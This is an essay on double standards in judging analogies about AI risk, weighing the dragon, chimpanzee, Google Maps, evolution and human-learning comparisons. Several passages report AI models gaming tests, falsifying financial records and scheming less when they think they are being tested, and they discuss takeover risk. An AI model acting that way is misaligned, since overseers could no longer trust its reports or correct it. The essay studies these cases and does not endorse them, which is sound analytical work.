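# Double standards in judging analogies about AI risk

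## What is an isolated demand for rigor?

An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies to an opponent's argument but not to their own arguments of the same kind. The phrase comes up often in debates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because those debates rely heavily on analogies. The systems that worry people most, those that could outmatch humanity as a whole, do not exist yet, so writers argue from more familiar cases such as biological evolution, child-rearing, nuclear weapons, electricity, and the Industrial Revolution. Each side accuses the other of dismissing inconvenient analogies by naming some difference from AI, while relying on analogies that differ just as much.

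A dispute from 2025 shows how the accusation can arise. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill every human. Some readers object that AI may improve slowly enough for people to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, since the adults would roast their owners either way. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) rejects this comparison, arguing that dragons do not exist and so nobody can know whether slower growth would make them safer. Yet a few paragraphs earlier, the paper makes its own comparison to beings that do not exist, humans engineered over many generations to become smart enough to easily defeat everyone else. It argues that these humans would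 pass through intermediate stages, that society could correct problems at each stage, and that the same holds for AI.

This does not prove unfairness. Human intelligence and genetic engineering are real, so a forecast about enhanced humans extends known facts in a way that a forecast about dragons does not. Barnett and colleagues also object, and call this more important, that developers have made language models more controllable from one version to the next. But their first objection, taken alone, would count against both comparisons, and they raise it against only one.

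### The parts of an argument from analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably, or at least plausibly, has it too. The familiar thing is the source case, and the thing under discussion is the target case. A disanalogy is a difference between them offered as a reason to reject or weaken the argument. The two comparisons above have the following parts.

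| Part | Dragons | Enhanced humans |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | Dragons that people raise and try to enslave | Humans whom engineers make smarter over generations |
| Target case | AI systems of growing ability | AI systems of growing ability |
| Shared feature | Weak at first, able to defeat ordinary people later | Weak at first, able to defeat ordinary people later |
| Conclusion | Slow growth brings no safety | Gradual growth allows people to find and fix problems |
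| Disanalogy that Barnett and colleagues raise | Dragons do not exist; real AI systems have become safer over successive versions | None |

Both arguments compare AI to something that grows up gradually, yet they reach opposite conclusions, so gradual growth alone cannot decide between them. The conclusions differ because the dragons hide their hostility until they are strong, while the enhanced humans show their faults early enough for others to respond. A useful disanalogy would therefore bear on whether a growing AI would reveal its faults or hide them. The nonexistence of dragons affects only how much evidence the analogy can supply, since an imaginary animal can illustrate a possibility but cannot show how often it occurs.

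Any two cases differ in some way, but a difference is relevant to an analogy only if it changes how likely the conclusion is, given the argument's other premises. Whoever names a difference has to show that it does this. David Hume thought that any dissimilarity weakens an analogy in proportion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that rule because some similarities and differences have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an absurd example of an irrelevant similarity. "Has the same color as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but nobody should expect congruent lines to gather in groups because swans of one color do. Similarly, electricity travels through wires and AI models run on chips, but that difference alone is no evidence of how quickly businesses will adopt either. The philosopher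 of science Mary Hesse included a version of the relevance requirement in her account of scientific analogy, which holds that the argument fails if the properties and causes that matter in the source case are known to be missing from the target.

No formula determines which differences those are. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has produced an acceptable set of rules for valid analogical inference, and the textbook guidelines can conflict. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because they too orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because it claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill appears to have dismissed it because people knew so little about the planets. Two careful readers can therefore weigh the same analogy differently without either being unfair, which is partly why accusations of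 unfairness are so hard to settle.

The right standard for an analogy also depends on its purpose. Some analogies are meant to make a conclusion more probable, and others only to show that it deserves investigation. A story about one tame animal that killed its keeper refutes the claim that a gentle upbringing always works, but it is almost no evidence of how often a gentle upbringing fails. A disanalogy can defeat an argument about how often something happens without weakening an argument that it can happen. A critic who treats an opponent's analogy as a forecast and his own as an illustration is therefore applying different standards, even if he doesn't appear to be.

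### Heraclitus and the stolen cattle

Scott Alexander described the general fault in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He begins with a passage by the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, the ancient Greek thinker who held that nobody can step into the same river twice. Perry imagines that Heraclitus has bought an ox, and a neighbor claims an equal right to it because it has changed since the sale and is no longer the ox Heraclitus paid for. Perry suspects that Heraclitus would quickly come up with a workable everyday notion of identity, under which the ox is still his.

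Alexander turns the story around and makes Heraclitus a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus explains that nothing stays the same over time, so the cattle belong to nobody. Then he takes the proceeds to a bank and expects the banker to recognize him as the same customer next week. The problem is that he applies his doctrine only when he wants other people's cattle. He could accept it fully and give up property, or admire it as philosophy while respecting ownership as everyone else does.

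Alexander objects to applying strict standards selectively, not to strictness itself. In another of his examples, an imaginary "Science Czar" receives a study showing that minimum wages help the economy. He asks for a stricter threshold of statistical significance, then for a randomized trial instead of a correlation, then for assurance that no one has buried contrary results. Each request is reasonable. Then a team reports that six restaurants in Ohio did slightly worse under a minimum wage, and the Czar declares the question closed, even though the result isn't statistically significant. His earlier requests seem unfair only because he later accepts much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion. By the same reasoning, Alexander doesn't object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom he describes as finding nearly everything insufficiently rigorous.

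The essay *Divergence causes isolated demands for rigor* argues that a critic who wants further objections will always find them. Its example is a dialogue about a drug that cures brain cancer in all fifty patients of a first trial and then in all 5,000 of a second. The questioner then raises doubts about the assumptions behind the statistics, the sensitivity of the scans and the meaning of the word "cure". The researcher protests that the same doubts would rule out every drug in medicine, but the questioner refuses to discuss other drugs, and this refusal makes the demand isolated. The essay also claims that people treat outsiders' ideas this way more than those of their own group, but it supports this only with anecdotes.

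Alexander's own use of the charge shows where it can go wrong. The journalist Matthew Yglesias had opposed humanitarian air strikes, arguing that the same money would save more lives if governments spent it on preventing malaria. Alexander replied that Yglesias would presumably never apply that test to public broadcasting. But supporters of the strikes defended them as a way to save foreigners' lives, which invites comparison with other ways of doing so, and nobody defends public television on that ground. Yglesias could therefore say that he had applied one standard to two different kinds of claim. Anyone testing for a double standard has to establish whether the two arguments are of the same kind.

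### Three behaviors under one charge

People who complain of isolated demands for rigor in the AI debate often have different conduct in mind. A May 2023 conversation on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, could illustrate the whole range of complaints. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, which comparisons she found helpful. She described people who raise a baby chimpanzee at home. It lives with them for years and charms the neighborhood, then one day gets scared and kills the person who raised it. Wiblin then tried to say what less worried people have in mind. He began with a can opener or a toaster, admitted that this was a little silly, and settled on a tool that people design for a purpose. Cotra suggested Google Maps as an example, but said the comparison fails because programmers wrote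 Google Maps deliberately, whereas modern AI models come from an automated search that their developers do not fully understand.

One possible complaint is that the comparison was chosen selectively. Dogs also grow up among humans and mostly turn out well, so why use a chimpanzee? Advocates ordinarily choose examples that help their case, which does no harm if listeners take the example as showing what could happen, but misleads them if they take it as showing what usually happens to minds that people raise. The same worry applies when people choose the comparison for an opponent's view, as in this conversation, where two people who did not hold the reassuring view picked the analogy for it.

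A separate complaint is that someone criticizes only the comparisons that hurt their case. This comes closest to what Alexander described, and showing it requires two judgments by the same person. Cotra named a specific difference between AI and Google Maps. Chimpanzees differ from AI models too, since they inherit their temperament from wild ancestors and nobody trains them on billions of pages of human writing. But Cotra gave a reason for treating the comparisons differently, which weakens the charge against her. She said that developing these models is more like breeding or raising an animal than writing software. She granted that models learn from human words and so probably see the world more as humans do than aliens would, but she worried about their motives. She also called analogies in general "really leaky" and asked for experiments that could distinguish between the competing pictures.

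A double standard is harder to judge when it involves silence. A reader may notice a bad comparison from an ally, say nothing, and correct an equally bad one from an opponent the next day. None of their statements is unfair on its own, so an accuser has to infer the double standard from a long record of what they did and did not correct. People also stay silent because they are busy or never saw the argument. Evidence that someone picks convenient examples does not show that they judge other people's examples unevenly, and neither habit shows what they would say about an ally's mistake if asked.

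### Danger and speed

How dangerous advanced AI will be and how fast it will arrive are separate questions, so the debate has more than two sides. A risk pessimist thinks a catastrophe caused by advanced AI is likely enough to call for drastic measures, while a risk skeptic thinks it is unlikely or that ordinary measures will handle it. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimists, and they use their dragon analogy to argue that slow progress would not save anyone.

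Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are skeptical about doom but expect upheaval. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Fortune reported that it predicts "explosive economic growth" as a result. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, at 2045 or later. They also doubted that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by rapidly improving itself. But they expect change to be fast once it begins, with an economy that doubles every year.

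Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, are also risk skeptics, but for nearly the opposite reason. In their "normal technology" view, AI will spread and people will control it much as they did electricity and the internet. They stress diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide use after its invention, and expect it to take decades. They can therefore agree with Mechanize's founders that doom is unlikely, but disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution or the slow electrification of factories is the better guide to AI's effect on the economy.

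A charge of inconsistency requires that the same person, or at least a group with a shared position, made both of the judgments being compared. This complicates accusations against "the skeptics" as a group. If Barnett rejects a historical comparison that Narayanan accepts, the two men disagree, but neither has applied a double standard. The same is true if some people who fear AI argue from evolution and others from arms races.

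### Training and natural selection

The most contested analogy in the debate compares the training of AI models to the evolution of humans, and readers need some familiarity with both to follow it.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers mostly by gradient descent. A training program runs the network on examples, scores its output, and calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. What the model learns depends on what the score measures. In the conversation with 80,000 Hours, Cotra's best guess was that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, learned first to predict the next word of a text, then to imitate answers that paid workers had written,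 and then to produce answers that human raters approved. The later stages matter because a pure word-predictor, when asked why the sky is blue, may reply with a list of similar questions, as web pages often do. The last stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the score, or reward, depends on how good the model's own output is.

Organisms differ in their genes, and genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations become more common. This process, natural selection, has no designer and no calculated direction of improvement. Biologists call an organism's success at spreading its genes its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts both its own offspring and the help it gives to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The evolution analogy starts from the fact that natural selection favored spreading genes and yet produced humans who want other things, such as ice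 cream or sex with contraception. The argument is that training may likewise produce AIs that want something other than what their developers rewarded.

Barnett and colleagues accept that natural selection and gradient descent both make repeated adjustments according to some objective, but they object that the two processes adjust different things. Natural selection changes the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent changes every parameter of the network that produces the behavior. They therefore prefer the analogy to human learning, in which people largely come to value what their upbringing rewarded, and trained AIs may largely come to value what their training rewarded.

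## How can a double standard be told from a fair preference?

It is fair to prefer a better analogy to a worse one. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu may be wrong to prefer the human learning analogy to the evolution analogy, but they gave a reason that readers can check.

Matthew Barnett (2024) complained in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* that many people who worry about AI seem happy to criticize reassuring analogies, and asked whether they test their own as rigorously. A commenter, Chris Leong, answered that nobody has ever embraced all analogies rather than just the useful and relevant ones. That is true, but people tend to find the analogies on their own side useful and relevant. A better check is whether their reason for rejecting an opponent's analogy would also rule out their own.

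### A test in five steps

The test needs two judgments by the same person, one rejecting an analogy and one relying on another.

1. State the conclusion that the speaker draws from each analogy, and whether the speaker calls it possible, plausible or probable.
2. Rewrite the objection to the rejected analogy as a general rule that mentions neither analogy.
3. Apply the rule to the favored analogy.
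4. If the favored analogy breaks the rule too, look for a stated reason why the difference matters in one case only.
5. Give one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Even treatment | The favored analogy satisfies the rule, or the critic admits that it does not and discounts it as well |
| Justified difference | The favored analogy breaks the rule, but a good reason explains why this does not harm its conclusion |
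| Double standard | The favored analogy breaks the rule, the critic relies on it anyway, and no stated or available reason excuses this |
| Too little text to tell | The record does not show what the critic concluded, or does not contain both judgments |

The first thing to check is how strong the conclusion is, because that determines how much evidence the analogy must supply. Suppose someone plans to open a restaurant. Another restaurant that closed within a year shows that failure is possible. If it closed because the rent was too high for its takings, and the new one would pay a similar rent, then failure is plausible, or likely enough to plan for. To call failure probable, or more likely than not, we would need to know how many comparable restaurants close, including those nobody thought to mention. Barnett similarly says that anyone using analogies as evidence of how often something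 happens should look for all the relevant examples, not only those that evoke a favored image.

The general rule is the easiest part of a double-standard accusation to rig. An accuser who uses a rule as broad as "a comparison fails if its source case differs from AI" will find double standards everywhere, because almost any analogy breaks it. A defender can instead write a rule that covers only the rejected analogy, such as "a comparison fails if its source case is a navigation program". A fair rule keeps to the difference that the critic named. Why that difference matters is a separate question, which comes up only if the favored analogy also has it.

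The test also allows for reasons that critics could have given but didn't, because critics often leave an obvious reason unsaid, especially in conversation. But a sympathetic reader can invent an excuse for nearly anyone, so a reason the reader supplies should count only if it fits what the critic said elsewhere.

### The chimpanzee and Google Maps

Barnett is a party to this dispute. In an April 2024 entry in his thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), he wrote that his views made him more optimistic about AI and that he spent much of his time pushing back against arguments for AI risk. His essay lists ten comparisons for AI, including Geoffrey Hinton's to nuclear weapons and Joe Carlsmith's to an engineered virus. He argues that such comparisons establish almost nothing about real AI systems but make people feel they have a model of them.

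His main example is the conversation in which Ajeya Cotra compared AI to a baby chimpanzee that grows up and kills its keeper. He asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He suspects the dog would have undermined her thesis, though he concedes this is hard to know. He agrees with her criticism of the Google Maps comparison, but doubts the chimpanzee is much better and thinks it should be examined just as rigorously.

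These are different complaints, and only the one about Google Maps includes two judgments to compare. Neither Cotra nor the host, Rob Wiblin, mentioned the golden retriever in that exchange, so she did not reject it. In 80,000 Hours' record of the conversation, she also credited an art podcast with the idea of comparing AI to a wild animal that someone raises, and she mentioned a lion cub before the chimpanzee. At most, her choice of animal shows that she picks convenient examples.

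The test can go further for Google Maps. Wiblin said, roughly, that the reassuring argument is that people design tools to do what they want and no tool has ever spun out of control, so there is little reason to expect AI to do so. That is a claim about what is probable. Cotra's claim about the chimpanzee was weaker, at least in its wording, because she said that "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult", however well someone had tried to raise it.

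She objected to the Google Maps comparison because of how Google Maps was made. As a general rule, her objection means that a comparison fails if the thing AI is compared to came about in a different way from AI. The chimpanzee comparison also fails by this rule, because a chimpanzee inherits its temperament. Barnett is therefore right that her objection, taken alone, counts against both comparisons.

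But Cotra preferred an animal that people breed or raise because people do not really understand what goes on inside living things either. The method of production matters so much for Google Maps because its programmers know roughly what they have written, and its good record depends partly on that knowledge, which AI developers lack. The chimpanzee's keeper also lacks such knowledge, and can misjudge the animal after years of living with it, however it got its temperament. If Cotra wanted to show only that developers could make the same mistake, the verdict is a justified difference.

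Barnett also objected that Google Maps was too easy a target. Leong thought the conversation handled the matter well, because discussing several pictures of AI is a good way to guard against bias, though he agreed that a comparison to a golden retriever or a child would have been a nice addition. Barnett replied that Google Maps misrepresents what informed optimists believe. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky had used the comparison in 2012, before the rise of modern neural networks, but Barnett said optimists such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson do not reason that way. Leong answered that lots of people do think of AI as a tool. Both could be right, since the public may hold a view that specialists have abandoned. Even so, Cotra's fair treatment of a weak comparison is little evidence of how she would treat a strong one.

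Other parts of the interview are better evidence of that. Cotra had written about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trustworthy adult to help him. He must hire someone to run it, but a dishonest candidate can do as well in his interviews as an honest one. Developers may face the same difficulty with AI models that are smarter than they are. When Wiblin asked her for important differences between the two cases, she replied that the child chooses among finished adults, whereas training changes one model gradually. Developers who understood training well enough might steer it away from deceptive models. Cotra thus raised a difference that makes her own alarming conclusion less likely.

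She also described the more hopeful view of some people, who think of training as raising a child who occasionally gets away with eating candy but usually gets caught. The child comes to feel that going behind people's backs isn't worth it, and the habit of honesty may last after the child has become powerful enough to deceive anyone. She presented this as a serious alternative with a very different estimate of the risk. She is a poor example of a pessimist who never tests her own analogies, although she did not test the chimpanzee analogy as she tested the heir analogy.

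### Is the golden retriever the more selected example?

One reader of Barnett's essay replied that the golden retriever is far more cherry-picked than the chimpanzee. Humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, so an animal that lives safely in a family home is the exception. The reader allowed that people might usually succeed when they try to domesticate a species, but added that each attempt took a long time and is still incomplete. Even if people could eventually domesticate lions, nobody should expect them to do it overnight.

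Barnett answered that it is just as easy to find reasons to think the chimpanzee is the worse comparison. Gradient descent selects AI models for good behavior, much as breeders selected dogs, whereas researchers do not generally breed chimpanzees for temperament. He called this a huge weakness of the chimpanzee analogy, which suggests taking a random animal out of the wild and bringing it home.

They disagree about which group of animals to count. The chimpanzee is more typical of all species, because most animals would make poor companions, while the golden retriever is more typical of animals that people have bred for temperament over many generations. The right group depends on whether training is more like capturing an animal or breeding one, and counting domesticated species cannot settle that. Cotra's own phrase, "breeding or raising", fits the dog at least as well as the chimpanzee.

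Still, selection alone isn't enough to support the dog analogy. Trainers can select only for behavior they notice, and another of Cotra's examples shows how this might go wrong. A model that should be writing code writes something that merely passes the developer's tests, and alters some financial records to make its profits look larger. The developer later discovers the useless code and penalizes the model for it, but misses the altered records. The model has then learned to avoid one kind of cheating while still getting rewards for another.

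Dog breeders cannot see motives either, and golden retrievers still mostly turned out gentle, which gives Barnett some support. But an AI model, unlike a dog, may know that it is being evaluated. In another 80,000 Hours interview, with the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, the host reported that training models not to scheme against their users and developers had greatly reduced scheming but not eliminated it. The models also schemed less when they thought someone was testing them. Selection for good behavior therefore has an effect, but developers may overestimate it if they judge by tests alone.

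Barnett said that there was no strong argument for preferring either the chimpanzee or the golden retriever as an analogy for AI, and that his real objection was to choosing analogies selectively at all. He criticized the chimpanzee analogy without exempting the dog analogy or claiming that AI will be like a golden retriever, so he treated this pair evenly.

### Does Cotra mean possible or likely?

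Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If Cotra's conclusion is that misalignment is possible, Barnett does not object, since he agrees that the chimpanzee analogy works well for that purpose. The golden retriever is then irrelevant, because no number of gentle dogs can show that a hand-raised animal never attacks. The reason Cotra gave also justifies treating Google Maps differently.

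The verdict changes if she concludes that misalignment is likely. A few stories about chimpanzees can't show how often upbringing fails, and to apply such a frequency to AI, she would also need to show that the source case acquired its motives in much the same way as AI does. Neither Google Maps nor the chimpanzee meets that requirement. Her stated reason no longer helps, because not understanding what goes on inside a system justifies uncertainty about its motives, not the belief that they are probably bad. She would be applying a double standard if she rejected Google Maps because of its origins but still used the chimpanzee as evidence that misalignment is likely. Her omission of dogs would also matter, because estimating how often upbringing fails requires counting the successes.

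The conclusion that misalignment is plausible falls between these readings. It requires some reason to think that whatever made the chimpanzee dangerous has a counterpart in AI. The chimpanzee had impulses that its upbringing did not remove, and Cotra argued separately that training could leave a model with a tendency to deceive, as in the case of the altered records. Most of the support for the conclusion comes from that argument, which the chimpanzee illustrates. The golden retriever weakens the case but does not defeat it, because a danger can be plausible even if some hand-raised animals are safe. Treating Google Maps differently is still justified on this reading.

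Her words give some support to each reading. She said that the animal "could" attack, warned that analogies are leaky, and elsewhere in the interview called an AI takeover plausible. But Wiblin had asked her for "mental models", which suggests a general picture of AI and not just a remote possibility, and she later said that Google Maps was not as good an analogy as some of the others. One of her reports has a stronger title, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. But that "likely" depends on nobody taking specific countermeasures, and she did not use the chimpanzee to argue for that claim in the interview. She is best read as using the chimpanzee to illustrate a plausible outcome, so Barnett has not shown a double standard on her part. He does have a point about listeners who came away thinking that the chimpanzee showed what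 usually happens.

The reader who defended the chimpanzee analogy also gave a more general argument for the weaker reading. The reader claimed that seven of the ten people whose analogies Barnett lists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 percent or less, and so aim only for plausibility. This doesn't follow, because someone who puts the chance at 40 percent is claiming far more than that a catastrophe deserves attention, and an analogy offered in support of that figure would have to give some information about how often such outcomes occur. A person's overall estimate also doesn't show what they meant a particular analogy to establish.

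### Domestic animals and aliens

Barnett complained more broadly in the discussion of his essay that he gets far more pushback for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing it to aliens, at least on forums where many people worry about AI. He finds this irrational, since people have long experience with domesticated animals and none with aliens. He accepted that some objections to the animal comparison might be sound, but complained mainly that people raise them selectively.

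Other participants defended the alien comparison. One pointed out that being real or familiar does not make something similar to AI. Another argued that people who compare AI to aliens openly admit their ignorance, since anyone can imagine friendly, hostile or indifferent aliens, whereas comparing it to today's language models may tempt people to assume that current patterns will continue. Barnett replied that the word "alien" often makes him think of something much more specific, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination that shares no history or concepts with humans.

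Nobody has met an alien, but this counts against comparing AI to aliens only for some conclusions. If a speaker means that people cannot predict what an advanced AI will want, the comparison is apt because people have no experience with aliens. But it is not evidence that AI will probably be hostile, since nobody has observed how aliens behave. Barnett does not say in his complaint which conclusion his critics accepted.

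It also lacks a record of the other judgment. He was comparing the reactions he remembered getting to one analogy with those he guessed he would get to another, and he called his memory "admittedly unreliable". The people who objected to his comparison with domesticated animals may not be the people who did not object to the one with aliens. Some may have disagreed with his point rather than his choice of animal, and others may object more often to conclusions they already doubt. The verdict is too short for a reader to tell. His impression may well be correct, but showing that would take a collection of actual exchanges.

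Barnett faced a similar charge himself. His essay ends with his own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society" and befriend hundreds of millions of people. A reader objected that this language implicitly compares AIs to human children, even though Barnett was asking people to rely less on analogies. Barnett replied that he had meant to evoke a picture, not to make an argument, and added a paragraph to clarify this. That reason is weak by his own standard, because he warns in the essay that analogies can leave people with false pictures whatever the speaker intends. But he also treated his picture and the alien one evenly, though only after the reader objected, by saying that his critic could find ways in which his picture was misleading, just as he could for the alien one.

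## Do critics of the evolution analogy test the human learning analogy as strictly?

People who reject the evolution analogy often replace it with the human learning analogy. They mainly argue that natural selection changes only genes, while learning and training change the mind itself. That is a good reason to prefer the human learning analogy. But children differ from AI models too, and these critics vary widely in how closely they examine those differences.

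### Pope's five reasons

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in detail against the evolution analogy in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the analogy and called human evolution the only known case. Pope replied that every human life is another case, because each person starts with a brain that finds certain things rewarding and ends up with values of some kind.

Natural selection affects those values only indirectly. It favors certain genes, which build a brain that can learn and reward circuitry that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful. The person then acquires values through experience. Children come to love ice cream, for instance, by eating it and enjoying it, not by inheriting a love of it. Pope argues that once we know how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and where the person grew up, we learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of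 the species. Training shapes an AI model's values without these intermediate steps.

He gives five reasons for relying more on human learning than on evolution:

1. Human learning resembles AI training more closely. Both act on the mind itself, and both brains and large AI models have far more adjustable parts than the genome.
2. There is more evidence from human learning, since billions of people have acquired values but the human species evolved only once.
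3. People differ somewhat in their brains, reward circuitry and upbringing, so they cover more of the range of possible learning processes than the evolution of one species does.
4. Researchers can observe people learning today and even run experiments, whereas they know little about the pressures on early humans.
5. Natural selection had no chance of making people value inclusive genetic fitness. No early human had the idea, so none could come to care about it, and selection cannot favor a trait that nobody has.

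The fifth reason weakens the evolution analogy most, because it attributes the failure to something that need not hold for AI. Human writing often discusses honesty and kindness, so developers who train a model on it do not face the same barrier. One reader asked Pope whether this reasoning also applies to values such as doing what is right, whose meaning even professional philosophers dispute. It applies less well to them, since Pope's point was that people mostly come to value things that are easy to form an idea of, such as dogs or lollipops.

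Pope estimated that about 60 percent of the evidence on how training shapes values comes from human learning and about 4 percent from evolution. He attributed the other 36 percent to sources including economics, politics, game theory and experiments on existing AI models. He said he had not considered these figures very deeply. He later said he had learned much more about deep learning and had shifted a lot of weight to results from machine learning, so the figures probably overstate how much he now relies on human learning.

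On his third point, he tests human learning, his preferred analogy, as strictly as evolution, the one he rejects. He grants that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, and says that this greatly limits any conclusion about AI from human learning. He then argues that evolution has the same weakness to a greater degree. Under the test for double standards, he treats the two analogies evenly here, because he discounts both for the same fault.

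He thinks someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power, though he adds that this depends on the person. But he denies that human learning shows alignment is easy. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed a family member, so people do not simply pursue whatever activates their reward circuitry. An AI could likewise end up wanting something other than its reward.

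Pope's second point is less even-handed. He counts each person as a separate observation and the evolution of the species as one, but people all inherited very similar reward circuitry from the same evolutionary history. Billions of lives are therefore billions of observations of how different upbringings affect people with human reward circuitry, but they are closer to a single observation of what will happen to a learner with quite different rewards. If the question is about such a learner, Pope's count exaggerates the advantage of his analogy.

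### The exploding cars

Pope later proposed a general rule that would exclude evolution altogether. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is about the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once while the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect this often cite humans' rise from a minor species to a dominant one in very little evolutionary time.

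Pope attributes the human leap to culture. Other animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, so only genetic change accumulates. If a human brain makes two small adjustments per second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns is passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they do not run billions of learning steps, delete the result and keep only a slight change to the design.

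He draws from this the rule that we should not cite an outcome when forecasting AI, even as an illustration, if we understand the mechanism behind it and AI development lacks that mechanism. He compares evolution to a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because its owners are "insane space clowns" who fitted landmines in place of hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from those explosions.

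The space clown story illustrates a ban on using evolution even as an illustration. This difference in treatment is justified, though it may look inconsistent, because the story isn't used to forecast anything about AI. It shows how an inference can fail, and an imaginary company can do that as well as a real one. But the story is persuasive largely because nobody would mistake landmines for a normal part of a car. Pope's opponents deny that the causes of evolution's failure were so peculiar, and the story can't show whether they were.

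Pope's rule also applies to human learning. If well-raised people are kind mainly because of inborn drives that AI models lack, the rule forbids citing their kindness as evidence that well-trained AIs will be kind. The rule would not affect his more modest claim that learners tend to value what they have found rewarding, because that claim does not depend on which things people find rewarding.

### Does "AI is easy to control" assume its comparison?

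In 2023 Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, published the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay complained that they treat aligning an AI as similar to aligning a human, except that developers can see and change all of the AI's parameters. The commenter thought Belrose and Pope had assumed this comparison without addressing whether humans start out with tendencies that make them easier to align, or whether it matters that an AI might be vastly more powerful than a person.

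This criticism is too harsh, judging by the passages that Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents cannot see or edit what goes on in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. These tools are crude, yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. AI developers have much better tools. They can calculate which changes to a model would produce the behavior they want, control everything it reads, and reset it after each experiment. Belrose and Pope conclude that AIs should be easier to control than people. They admit that children rebel and that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. They also argue that as AIs become more powerful, each controllable generation can help to control the next.

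So they do argue for the comparison and discuss differences between humans and AI. But the differences they stress mostly favor AI, and their argument works only if parents' crude tools are what make people turn out well. Byrnes, who works on how to make a future "brain-like" AI safe, doubts this. He favors the idea that children have inborn drives to fit in, imitate role models and care about others over the idea that upbringing gradually sculpts them into decent adults. He finds it almost as absurd to credit parents with their children's kindness as with their children's four-chambered hearts. Seth Herd, another commenter on the essay, pointed to sociopaths who had normal upbringings as evidence that genes matter.

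Other writers make similar points. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a "steering subsystem" that directs what the rest of the brain learns and when. Its signals resemble the scores that developers use to train AI, but are more varied and elaborate and differ between species. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* says that a child is "already wired" to want things like those its parents want, whereas an AI's developers have to specify a safe target themselves.

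Belrose and Pope did consider inborn drives. They wrote that parents use rewards suited to those drives, emphasized that the drives are fairly simple, and said that developers take the place of an AI's innate reward system. Byrnes replies that a simple solution doesn't help until somebody finds it. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would fill only hundreds of lines of informal computer code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He also objects that human feedback teaches an AI the preferences of adults, which are quite different from the drives that helped produce them. For example, an adult's sense of humor is little like the hormones and brain signals that he thinks underlie laughter.

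Byrnes himself partly supplies a better reply to his argument. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and Byrnes thinks most of its behavioral tendencies come from this stage. It might therefore pick up kind behavior without having the drives that made the people who wrote the text kind. But he adds that people imitate others because they want to, whereas a language model imitates as a direct result of how it works. This reply therefore relies on evidence from language models, and the human learning analogy adds little to it.

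A difference in peers could matter as well as the difference in inborn drives. The AI researcher Sam Marks, who agrees with Belrose and Pope that evolution is a misleading guide to many aspects of alignment, suggested that people learn to care about cooperation partly because they grow up among others about as capable as themselves. An AI may deal mostly with other AIs. Marks wrote that if the analogy holds, it would then learn to care about those AIs rather than about us.

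People also have limited power, so most of our evidence of human decency comes from people whom others could have stopped or punished. Belrose and Pope's remark about selfishness suggests that some of this decency depends on those constraints. Pope's dog lover with great power is a thought experiment, and nobody has observed how a person who could overpower everyone else behaves.

AI developers can also run many copies of one model. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, estimated that even AIs with exactly human abilities would by default pose perhaps a 15 percent risk of catastrophic misalignment, because companies would want to run enormous numbers of them at high speed. A flaw in a model is present in every copy, so its effects can reach further than those of a flaw in one person's character. But copying also helps developers, because they can test one copy in thousands of situations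 before they release the rest.

Despite these differences, Belrose and Pope can still say that developers have more control over what a model learns than parents have over what a child learns. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* objects that having a model's parameters is very different from understanding them, but gradient descent can change a model's behavior even when nobody understands the result. Belrose and Pope are therefore justified in treating the two analogies differently on the question of control.

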